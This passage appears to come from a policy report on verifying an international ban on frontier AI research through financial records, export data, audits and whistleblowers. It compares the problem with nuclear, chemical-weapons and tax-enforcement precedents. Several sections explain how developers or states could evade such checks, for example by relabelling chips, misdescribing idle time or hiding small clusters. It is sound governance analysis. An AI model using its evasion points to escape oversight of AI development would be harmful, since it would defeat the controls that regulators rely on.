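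Marinova's *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (2014) reports that the agency receives these enquiries as complete originals. The full text matters because a reference number or return address may link an enquiry to one in another country, as in the PHRC case. A supplier in Germany and another in Japan would each see a single strange request, and only someone with both requests could see that one buyer was working through a list of items.

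Marinova describes two other sources. Analysts search published trade statistics for the customs codes that cover relevant goods, and they use business directories to find out what a country's own factories can make. The directories help identify parts missing from the import data, since a country that makes a part at home will not import it.

The analysts then compare all this with what governments have declared. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows one of them, Malin Ardhammar, as she checks the quantities and types of goods, the dates and places of transactions, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and the descriptions of nuclear facilities. The agency regularly monitors some goods, such as uranium and reactor parts. It looks at others, such as lasers and carbon fibre, case by case because most buyers are innocent. If something doesn't match,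 the agency can question the government or send inspectors.

Inspectors could check AI hardware in much the same way. An authority could compare declared accelerators with sales and customs records, and ask distributors and cloud companies to report requests they had refused. Customs codes would be a weak point, because an AI server can fall under the same broad heading as an ordinary one. Published statistics show trade between countries but don't name the companies, so inspectors would need the individual customs declarations to follow a shipment.

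The agency's system depends on voluntary reporting. Its staff once proposed that the governing board ask every member state for data on exports, enquiries and refusals, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on a recommendation. In 2009 the agency did not regularly receive the refusals that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of exporting countries, shared with each other. Tarvainen also warns that governments may not know what passes through their free-trade zones, and that a government running a secret programme will not report itself. A treaty on AI could make this reporting compulsory from the start, which would be easier than asking for it later.

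### What a bank can add

Bank Sepah knew that PHRC was the real buyer, but as an Iranian bank it had no reason to warn anyone. American banks, by contrast, file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Wasil and colleagues cite these reports as a precedent.

Since 2022 FinCEN and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, have issued joint alerts to help banks recognise buyers evading the controls. A bank can spot most of the warning signs without understanding the technology. They include a new company that starts paying electronics suppliers soon after a restriction takes effect, and a customer whose bills are paid from a country that has no part in the deal.

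Each alert gives banks a search term to include in their suspicious activity reports. The term was "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" for goods bound for Russia and "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" for evasion of export controls elsewhere. Banks file millions of these reports a year, most of them unrelated to exports, and the term lets an export-control agent find the relevant ones in seconds. A verification authority could do the same by agreeing a term for payments connected with accelerators.

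But the term doesn't help when the bank can't tell what a payment bought. A $2 million payment to a server distributor looks the same whether it bought accelerators or office computers, so the bank may report a harmless customer or miss a smuggler. PHRC's gamma camera was an exception because the letter of credit described the goods. Buyers who know and trust the seller can transfer the money without a letter of credit, and a smuggler has good reason to do so. Investigators then have to learn from the seller or from customs what the money paid for.

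### Following accelerators

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. This encouraged smugglers to buy through other countries, so investigators had reason to trace accelerators as they had once traced centrifuge parts. The same chip suits a hospital's research group and a military laboratory, so investigators learn little from its specification and have to rely on the buyer, the payments and the address.

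In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran a small California company with sending Nvidia accelerators to China without licences. The company's export records listed freight businesses in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients. According to prosecutors, those businesses do not appear to have paid for the goods, and the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. The listed recipients and the payments might each have seemed normal alone, but together they suggested that the accelerators were going to the companies that had paid for them.

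In a Florida case that November, the company that bought the accelerators had a name that suggested an estate agency, but prosecutors said it had never done any property business. In a Texas case made public in December 2025, prosecutors said that people had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and misdescribed the goods in shipping papers. An inspector who compared only the customs declaration with the label on the box would have found that they agreed. The manufacturer's serial numbers and the original invoice would have been harder to change.

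The delays were shorter than in Iran. The exports in the California case allegedly began in late 2022, nearly three years before the charges, while the Texas shipments began in late 2024 and the case became public about a year later. Even so, these delays are long enough to train several models. The evidence in a criminal charge also may not be what started the investigation. An informant or a suspicious distributor may have prompted it, with investigators obtaining the bank records later under a court order.

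Such cases show how smuggling works but give little indication of its total size. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 how many accelerators smugglers had taken to China in 2024. Its upper figure was many times its lower one, as one would expect when the evidence has to come from press reports, resellers' offers and failed smuggling attempts. A verification authority would face the same uncertainty, since accelerators already smuggled would probably be missing from the first declarations under a treaty.

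In May 2025 the Commerce Department published warning signs for sellers of AI chips. They include a customer who bought no such chips before the 2022 rules, gives a residential address, or will not say where the hardware is going. Another is a lack of evidence that the destination data centre has the electricity, cooling or space to run what the customer has ordered.

An investigator can check the last of these with arithmetic. At Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, a buyer of 10,000 needs about 14 megawatts. If the only building it has leased can supply 3 megawatts, that building can run about 2,100, and an investigator would ask where the other 7,900 are. The power company and the landlord can confirm the building's limit.

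An honest buyer can fail the Commerce Department's test. Anthropic leased its site in Kentucky more than a year before it could use it, and a company that expects a shortage may buy hardware before its building is ready. A reseller may have no data centre at all. If the accelerators are waiting for a building, though, the wait should have an end date, and an inspector can ask for the construction contract, count the crates in storage and come back when the power is due to be switched on. The test also fails to catch a buyer that has enough room but rents the machines to someone else over the internet, because the hardware stays at the location listed in the export papers. Only the cloud company's customer records would show who is using it.

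## How often would the checks miss a violation or raise a false alarm?

Tax offices have tested whether people cheat less when someone else reports the same figure. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

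The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers, had also reported to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Opportunity seems to matter a great deal, because the two rates should have been similar if Danes were simply unwilling to cheat. The comparison is imperfect because self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. Auditors also count only the evasion they find, and unrecorded cash is hard to find.

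A cloud company's total bill resembles income reported by an employer, while the developer's account of how it used the computing resembles income reported only by the taxpayer. If developers behave like Danish taxpayers, inspectors can expect few false totals and should worry more about false accounts of how the computing was used.

### Misreporting moves to what nobody checks

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied the first large-scale use of third-party records by Ecuador's tax office. The office calculated each firm's revenue from customers' purchase reports, credit card sales, customs data and bank records. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than it had calculated, asking for a corrected return within ten business days. The returns were already more than a year old, so firms could change only what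 they reported.

Only 10–20% of the firms filed a correction. Some notices never reached the right person, and legal constraints made it hard for the office to prosecute firms that ignored their notices.

The firms that responded paid little more tax, because they added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they added. In the two later rounds, the notice included the office's own figure, and 36% of the firms that filed a correction matched it exactly. In a sample notice, the firm had declared $190,500 and the office had calculated $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A firm that responded at the average rates would have added about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs, raising its taxable profit by only $2,400.

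Firms tended to add costs that the tax office could not easily verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". Carrillo and colleagues doubt that much of this came from firms forgetting both sales and the costs of making them. Of the notified firms, 28% had originally declared no revenue at all, and the profit rate on the added sales was unrelated to the rate on the original return. Some of the new costs may still have been genuine, but the tax office could not tell which without an expensive audit.

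An AI developer could respond in the same way, by explaining any gap with extra idle time, so an inspector should ask for the idle hours before revealing the size of the gap. The developer would then have to guess how much idle time to claim, and a guess that was too low would leave part of the gap unexplained. In Ecuador's first round, the notice did not state the amount, and firms that responded added only 36 cents of revenue for each dollar of the gap, compared with 93 cents when they knew the figure. The rounds covered different years and firms, though, so the wording of the notice may not explain the whole difference.

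Ecuadorian firms could also mislead the tax office by leaving out some sales and some costs together. The office relied heavily on profit as a share of revenue when it chose whom to audit, and these firms could still report a normal profit rate. In 26% of returns, firms declared lower costs than their suppliers' records implied. A developer could similarly leave out both the staff and the computing of a hidden project, and its number of researchers per accelerator would still look normal. To catch this, an inspector would need staff and computing totals from sources outside the developer.

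### Honest records often disagree

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare each year how much of certain dual-use chemicals they exported to and imported from each other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, compares the exporter's and importer's declarations. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy arises when the two countries' figures differ by more than a threshold, or when one declares a trade above the threshold and the other declares nothing.

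Most of the larger trades fail this test. OPCW (2025) reports discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 above-threshold transfers declared for 2023, involving 89 countries. The Stimson Center reports almost the same rate for 2019 (581 of 817) and says that rates in earlier years were similar.

It is very unlikely that 89 countries are hiding chemical weapons. Bookkeeping probably explains most of the discrepancies, and the OPCW responds by helping governments resolve them. According to the WTO, countries lacked a common understanding of the words "import" and "export", so in 2008 the convention's members agreed on how to use them in declarations. More than a decade later, the figures still disagreed about 70% of the time. Shipments in transit at the end of the year can also cause discrepancies.

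Accelerators would raise the same questions. A company could have a chip made in Taiwan, built into a server in Malaysia and sold through Singapore to a buyer in Europe, and each government might report a different import or export. Invoices should match better than national totals, because a buyer or seller loses money if the amount is wrong, while nobody loses money when two governments report different quantities of a chemical.

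Errors in declarations are also common at individual sites. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites and recorded no "uncertainties", its term for doubts about compliance. In 108 of those inspections it still recommended adding information to the declaration. Mistakes in declarations had also made three sites appear to need inspection when they did not.

Sometimes the discrepancies are real omissions. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding one production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. Inspectors also visited sites and took samples, so comparing documents was only part of the work. By the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues were still open.

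### South Africa's uranium

South Africa shows how much work it can take to clear up a single discrepancy, even when the country cooperates. It agreed to IAEA inspections in September 1991 and declared all its nuclear material a few weeks later. An IAEA team then checked whether the declaration was complete.

The team calculated a balance for uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less. The uranium-235 entering the plant should therefore equal the amount in the product and waste, plus any losses. In September 1992 the team reported apparent discrepancies in the balances for both of South Africa's enrichment plants. The smaller plant had produced weapons-grade uranium, so a shortfall there could have meant that South Africa had kept some of that uranium. In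 February 1993 American officials were unsure whether South Africa had disclosed all its bomb-grade material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

South Africa had already given the team a long summary of its past production and transfers, as the IAEA reported in 1992. To resolve the discrepancy, team members made four more visits and re-examined records of when the smaller plant had run and when it had been shut down. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work substantially reduced the discrepancy, and the balance for the plant is consistent with the uranium that went in, given the usual uncertainty of such data.

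As a second check, the team used many thousands of operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced. Technical reports described chemical losses, peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and building materials, that had reduced its output. The estimate agreed with South Africa's declaration. The operator had supplied the records for both checks, although the team also received samples of the originals.

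By September 1993, almost two years after it began, the team had not resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant. It had given that plant lower priority because it made only low-enriched uranium. During the same period, the agency carried out more than 150 inspections in the country. An AI verification authority could put that much effort into one or two alarms, but probably not into hundreds.

South Africa had also hidden a past nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors could not detect from the balance because all the uranium was still there. It had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then melted down their uranium by 6 September 1991, before inspections began. A former IAEA inspector recalls in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that South Africa presented the resulting ingots as part of its first inventory. The team therefore reported in 1992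 that it had found no evidence of missing material. Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons.

South Africa had also kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal of little value. An AI developer might keep equally poor records of old graphics cards or small experiments, which are cheap but could still be useful for restricted research.

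### How many alarms would be real?

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 reconciliations, ten of which conceal a violation, and the check flags 80% of the violations and 5% of the honest cases. It would raise eight correct alarms and about 50 false ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the detection rate or the false-alarm rate for AI developers.

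| | Concealing a violation | Honest | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reconciliations | 10 | 990 | |
| Alarm on one check | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Alarm on both of two independent checks | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

One check would raise about 58 alarms, eight of them real. A second check of the same quality on those 58 cases would clear nearly all the false alarms, and 72% of the remaining alarms would be real. But inspectors who act only when both checks raise an alarm would miss 3.6 violations on average instead of two.

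Inspectors could instead investigate whenever either check raised an alarm. They would catch 9.6 of the ten violations, but they would also investigate about 97 honest cases, and only 9% of the alarms would be real. The better rule depends on whether a missed violation does more harm than a wrongful investigation, and on how intrusive the investigation is. Inspectors could reasonably ask for one more invoice on much weaker evidence than they would need to search an office.

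The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often honest records disagree. If they disagreed as often as the chemical trade declarations do, the false alarm rate would be 70% instead of 5%, and only about 1% of alarms would be real. Violators make up the same share of all reconciliations, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a violation.

Repeating a check also makes a false alarm more likely. An honest developer with a 5% chance of an alarm each month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, if the months are independent. Inspectors would therefore need a rule for closing a case once they had explained the discrepancy that raised the alarm.

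An alarm is more likely to be real if inspectors already had reason to suspect the company. If they reconciled only the accounts of companies about which they had received a credible tip, and 10% of those companies were violating the rules, 64% of the alarms from a single check would be real. The check would be no more accurate than before, but it would cover fewer honest companies and so raise fewer false alarms.

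### When two checks share a mistake

The improvement from 14% to 72% assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, but one mistake could easily affect both. If a supplier's clerk recorded a delivery of 500 servers under the wrong customer, the supplier's invoice and shipping record would both contradict an honest developer's declaration, because both came from the same entry. An inspector who compared the declaration with each record would get two alarms, but the second would add no evidence.

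The next table uses the same illustrative rates but varies the share of false alarms that have such a common cause. These false alarms always recur on the second check, while the others recur 5% of the time.

| False alarms with a common cause | Honest cases still flagged after two checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 72% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 47% |
| 25% | 14.2 | 31% |
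| 50% | 26.0 | 20% |

Even if only a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause, more than half of the alarms that remain after both checks are false. An inspector would gain more by checking a supplier's invoice against a meter reading from the electricity company than against another document from the supplier.

Missed violations can have a common cause too. Wasil and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese" model, which combines imperfect methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. This fails if every method misses the same violation. They list the main way to evade each method, and a government could use several at once. It could make its own chips to avoid customs, build the data centre underground to hide it from satellites, and keep the project small and secret to limit the number of potential whistleblowers. If the government also owned the bank and the electricity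 company, the inspector's five methods might provide no independent evidence.

### Projects that financial checks would miss

A secret state project is the clearest case of a violation the checks could miss. Scher compares it to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Spending on that programme attracted attention in 1943, when Harry Truman's Senate committee on waste in war contracts began asking about an enormous construction project at Hanford in Washington State. Truman agreed to leave it alone when Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to. The committee could not have learned from construction bills that the plant would make plutonium. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after becoming president.

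Truman's committee had legal powers, worked for the same government and had found the right site, yet it stopped when a cabinet secretary asked it to. Foreign inspectors would start with fewer advantages. But Hanford was too big to hide completely, and its spending led the committee to it. A secret AI project might be less conspicuous. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $310 million, which a large country could easily fit into a classified military budget.

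The checks could also miss chips that a developer or government bought before an agreement. If the seller's records from those years are missing, the inspector has no starting count, and records of later purchases will match the declaration even if it omits the earlier chips. Accelerators smuggled abroad before an agreement would be especially hard to count, because the sellers' records would name the wrong owner.

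Chips made at home would not appear in other countries' export data or in foreign sellers' records. Foreign suppliers might still have sold the factory its machines and materials, so inspectors could estimate how many chips it was able to make, much as the IAEA estimated the output of South Africa's enrichment plant. The estimate would give an upper limit on production but would not show where the chips went.

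The checks would miss very small projects because these projects need so little hardware. Eight H100s, which would cost about $250,000, were enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

These gaps make the example's 80% detection rate optimistic for many kinds of violator. That rate might be realistic for a large company hiding a big training run, but for a single researcher with a few accelerators it would be close to zero.

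### How many accelerators would stay hidden?

A member of the MIRI team that drafted the treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows the number. The unmonitored chips could include accelerators hidden before the agreement and gaming graphics cards bought in bulk and modified, although he thinks inspectors could easily notice the bulk purchases.

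The danger differs greatly between the two ends of this range. Under the European Commission's assumptions about the speed of an H100, 10,000 of them could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, in a little over two days. In a year they could do about four training runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and 500,000 could do about 200. The real number of runs would be lower if the accelerators were scattered among many owners, because training one large model requires fast connections between them. Even so, 10,000 H100s would give a competent covert project plenty of computing power.

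He is nevertheless optimistic, largely because he expects inspectors to account for almost all new accelerators. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count components at each stage and check that the factories destroyed defective parts. He acknowledges that China is developing its own supply chain but still thinks monitoring production is feasible.

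Hidden accelerators would break, and their owners would struggle to replace them. The failure rate is uncertain. If 10% failed each year, which is only an assumption, 500,000 would fall to about 174,000 after ten years. That would still be a large stock, so monitoring production would help only slowly.

Another reason is that the draft would not make accelerators worthless. Companies could keep using them to run existing models, provided that inspectors could monitor them. Legal owners would therefore have less reason to sell them cheaply for cash to strangers, including criminals, and the seller's and buyer's records would be more likely to survive.

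He also relies on checks that have nothing to do with money. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would have to show inspectors the code, which could use only approved methods. A covert group might invent a method on a few hidden accelerators but could not test it at scale on monitored ones without revealing it. It would have to run those tests on its own hidden accelerators, so the size of that stock matters.

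Researchers are a further limit. His gut estimate is that if the 500 most important people stopped working on frontier AI, progress on methods would fall to about a third of its current rate. That would still be a lot of progress. He expects that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would pay for more intrusive checks if the first ones proved too weak, and would threaten to destroy the data centres of countries that refused them.

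He thinks verification would be harder once AI systems could take over the research, so he wants states to reach an agreement soon. Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of its work suggest that this shift has already begun.

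## Who could demand these records, and what would protect them?

Most of the records inspectors would want already exist, but the agencies and companies that keep them can rarely share them with outsiders. Lawmakers wrote the confidentiality rules long before anyone proposed a ban on AI research, so the rules don't provide for AI inspectors.

The table gives the broad position in the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and most of their large suppliers.

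| Who has the records | What they have | Could an American AI inspector get them? | Could a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Company filings, and internal records from its investigations | Yes, at the SEC's discretion, by showing a need and promising confidentiality | Yes, on the same terms |
| PCAOB | Audit firms' working papers | Only if Congress added the inspector to the short list of recipients | Only its regulator of auditors |
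| Internal Revenue Service | Tax returns, wage reports, research tax claims | Only under a new exception, or a court order in a criminal case | Tax treaty partners, generally for tax purposes |
| FinCEN | Banks' suspicious activity reports | Probably, if the inspector worked for a regulator, law enforcement or an intelligence agency | Its financial intelligence unit |
| Commerce Department | Export licence applications and exporters' declarations | For export-control enforcement, or if the Secretary of Commerce found it in the national interest | Only with a similar finding or an agreement |
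| Electricity company | Meter readings and bills | Usually with the customer's consent or a legal order, though state rules differ | Only by asking American authorities for help |

Tax records have the strongest protection. An American tax official who deliberately reveals a return without authority commits a felony. But Congress has opened tax files for many other purposes, such as collecting child support and awarding student aid, so an exception for AI inspectors would not be unusual. Without one, inspectors could not compare a developer's research tax claim with its declaration.

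FinCEN can share more easily, but it may have little to share while buying accelerators is legal. That would change if a research ban also made it a crime to pay for restricted research, because banks would then have to report payments they suspected of funding it. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people but not companies, so a federal agency with subpoena power could demand Anthropic's bank records without following the procedure it would need for the records of one of Anthropic's researchers.

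In Europe, the Commission's AI Office can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. Since providers don't have to count most exploratory research as training, such a request would probably not cover the full ledger.

Foreign inspectors would face further obstacles. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without government approval. A Chinese cloud company that answered a foreign inspector's confirmation request might break that law. A treaty would have to require each government to let its companies reply.

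### The audits now on the calendar

American developers will soon have outside auditors of another kind. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board. According to the National Law Review, the accord carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It sets no qualifications for the auditors, and the companies don't have to publish the results.

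CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to agree dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for the board committees to meet by 31 January too. The auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", and it could do this without examining invoices, for example by confirming that a model does not break into other people's computers.

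Three of the companies at that meeting supply computing to competitors. Nvidia sells chips, while Google and SpaceX provide accelerators to Anthropic. They could voluntarily confirm to each customer's auditor what they had delivered. They would have to reply only to the auditor, because competitors that exchange prices risk breaking antitrust law. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest suppliers, did not sign the accord.

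Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory under Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) states that neither California nor New York requires an audit, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's version required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify.

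The Illinois audit covers safety procedures. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for that task, which would seldom include a chip invoice. The trade group TechNet complained that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. That complaint would apply less to a financial audit that only checked whether 500 servers had arrived, but deciding what the servers were for would be as subjective as judging safety.

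Another part of the Illinois law could help with financial checks sooner. From 1 January 2027, large developers operating in the state must file a disclosure statement. Privately owned developers must name everyone who owns, or owned in the previous five years, at least 5% of the company. An inspector could compare those names with the owners of the developer's suppliers to look for related parties. The law does not cover government projects, because it defines developers as non-governmental organisations.

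### More detail in published accounts

Inspectors will be able to get some figures without any legal power, because a new accounting rule will make listed companies publish them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, issued the rule, ASU 2024-03, in November 2024. Companies will have to break down each main expense line, such as research and development, in a note to their accounts. The categories include inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation and the amortisation of intangible assets, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*.

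The rule applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later. The board settled those dates in June 2024 (Deloitte, *FASB Discusses Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, 2024) and clarified them in 2025 without changing them, according to a company filing reposted on fdd.ninja. A company that uses the calendar year would therefore publish its first full breakdown in early 2028. Private companies are exempt, though the accounting firm RSM advises those planning a share sale to prepare.

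The breakdown would be most useful for tracking staff. If a listed developer announced in June 2027 that it had stopped all research, the pay within its research expenses should fall sharply by 2028. If the pay within its cost of revenue rose by the same amount, an inspector would ask whether the researchers were doing different work or had only been reclassified. The rule would reveal less about rented computing, which has no category of its own and could end up in an unexplained remainder. If a developer owned its chips, depreciation would at least show how it had divided them between research and customers.

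### Proposals to publish more

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants developers to publish more about how far AI has taken over their research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list five kinds of information, including progress towards automating research and how companies manage its risks, but not spending. They note that no law requires companies to disclose the vast majority of this information. Even for the technical information, they recommend voluntary publication, and would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

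They support similar duties in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. Officials would learn from these summaries about the danger of using AI for research, but not how many accelerators developers used for it.

Another of the institute's ideas would need those numbers. Fist and colleagues propose that, if automated research passed a danger threshold, the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Officials would have to know how a company used its computing before and after the change. A developer that earned a tax break for moving 10,000 accelerators from training research to safety research could leave them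 where they were and rename the projects. An inspector could detect this with the same job-level records and random reviews that would be used under a ban, and the developer would have a financial reason to keep the records.

### A resident accountant or records on request?

An authority could place an accountant inside each large developer or ask for records when it needed them. American nuclear regulators take the first approach and, as Scher notes, have kept full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A resident at an AI developer could watch purchase orders as staff entered them and ask about a strange one the same day. After a few years, however, the resident might become too sympathetic to the company. The nuclear regulator moves its inspectors on after about seven years to prevent this.

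Requiring records only on request would cost less and suit smaller developers better, but the delay between request and answer would give a dishonest company time to falsify them. The authority could shorten the deadline to a day or two and ask the supplier for the same document on the same morning. It could also require developers to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each month's ledger, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Scher mentions a similar signed record for software code. The authority would see the ledger only when it needed to, and could then tell whether the company had changed it. The fingerprint would not show whether the original entries were true.

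### Full ledgers or a yes-or-no answer

In the least intrusive check, a trusted accountant would read the ledgers and tell the authority only whether they matched the declaration. This would keep supplier prices confidential, since a cloud company would not want its other customers to learn what discount its best customer gets.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal confidential figures. Suppose a rival government knew that a developer paid between $2 and $6 an hour for each accelerator, and could choose the questions. It could ask whether the price was above $4, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten questions would reveal the price to within half a cent. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. Inspectors rarely need the price, so the supplier can report accelerator-hours, delivery dates and addresses without it.

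A yes-or-no answer would also leave out the small details that connect one case to another, such as the message numbers that linked Iran's Physics Research Center to a university's orders. A few analysts would have to see original documents, perhaps under a rule like the one in Illinois, which lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises without copying it or taking notes.

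Computers could check some of the records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where programs can check confidential information without revealing it. They designed it to check AI computations, which they think would take several years of work. Matching a supplier's ledger with a developer's declaration is a much easier calculation. But the program would only show whether the two files agreed, so someone would still have to check that the supplier had sent its real ledger.

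### Signatures and replies

Executives could also certify their companies' declarations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports each quarter. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. Scher suggests that an AI developer could have five or more employees from different divisions state that no restricted research is under way or planned.

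For a financial check, the statement should be more specific. It could list every site, bank account, supplier of computing and related party, and the heads of finance, research and infrastructure could sign it. If inspectors later found an unlisted cloud account, prosecutors might show that the list was false without proving what anyone had done with the accelerators. They would still have to prove that the signatory knew the list was false. Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and an executive whose own government had ordered the work would have little reason to fear prosecution there.

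The signatures might do more to encourage tips. A junior accountant who knows about an account can see that it is missing from a list the finance director signed. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects thanks to their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. An authority could offer similar rewards to staff at suppliers.

Suppliers would need legal protection before they replied to confirmation requests. Cloud contracts usually include confidentiality clauses, so a customer might sue a vendor for answering truthfully. American law protects banks from lawsuits over suspicious activity reports and forbids them to tell the customer about a report. Under the same two rules, a cloud company could answer an inspector without alerting the developer.

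### What should an unexplained residual set off?

Since most alarms are likely to be false, the first response should be private and require little effort. For the 1.44 million unexplained accelerator-hours in the invented example at the start, the inspector would ask for a written explanation within, say, ten days, and meanwhile get the usage logs from the cloud company. If neither explained the hours, the inspector might then sample jobs from that month and make an unannounced visit to the staff who ran them. Only a conflict between two independent sources, or a credible tip, would justify searching offices and computers.

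For that last step, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. He also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. Such a demand is a public accusation, and the government that makes it is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

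The convention also shows how much confidentiality rules can limit an inspection. The inspected state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers. Inspectors can still detect a nerve agent from a soil sample, but at an AI company, logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence. An AI treaty would have to guarantee access to certain systems, such as purchasing records and the job scheduler, whatever else the company could conceal.

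The parties should also agree on when a case ends. An honest developer that had lost its logs might never be able to explain 1.44 million hours, and a dishonest one could offer a new excuse every month. The parties could set a deadline after which the developer must accept closer monitoring, such as live job logs, without a finding of guilt. Until then, inspectors would have to keep the case confidential. News of an alarm at a listed company such as Anthropic would move its share price, so the authority would have to ban its staff from trading in the companies they inspect.

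### Why governments might refuse

Governments would worry about security as well as prices. A complete list of data-centre leases shows where a rival will have computing capacity two years from now, and a cloud company's customer list may include the armed forces. A state may therefore believe that being open enough to prove its compliance would make it less safe. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

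Companies' trust would also depend on which agency received the records. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If that body received a Chinese developer's records, the developer would reasonably assume that American spies could read them. American companies would assume the same about any Chinese agency. A separate international staff, with criminal penalties for leaks in every member state, would be easier to trust, though a government could still try to recruit someone on the staff.

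Officials could also use the records at home to punish critics or threaten companies with repeated audits. To limit this, the law could forbid using inspection records in tax, immigration or unrelated criminal cases, and require a log of every search an inspector makes. The ban would sometimes protect wrongdoers, such as a developer that had evaded tax.

Past agreements suggest that states will accept a lot of scrutiny but keep the power to refuse some of it. When the United States wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into law in 1998, Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention forbids refusals.

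China's dispute with the PCAOB is closer to a financial check. For over a decade China kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting audit firms whose Chinese clients had sold shares in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could ban trading in those shares. The two sides agreed on inspections in 2022, which took place in Hong Kong, and that December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access. China let American inspectors read Chinese companies' financial papers only after those companies stood to lose access to American investors. An AI treaty might need a similar incentive, such as access to foreign chips.

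### Does the danger justify the intrusion?

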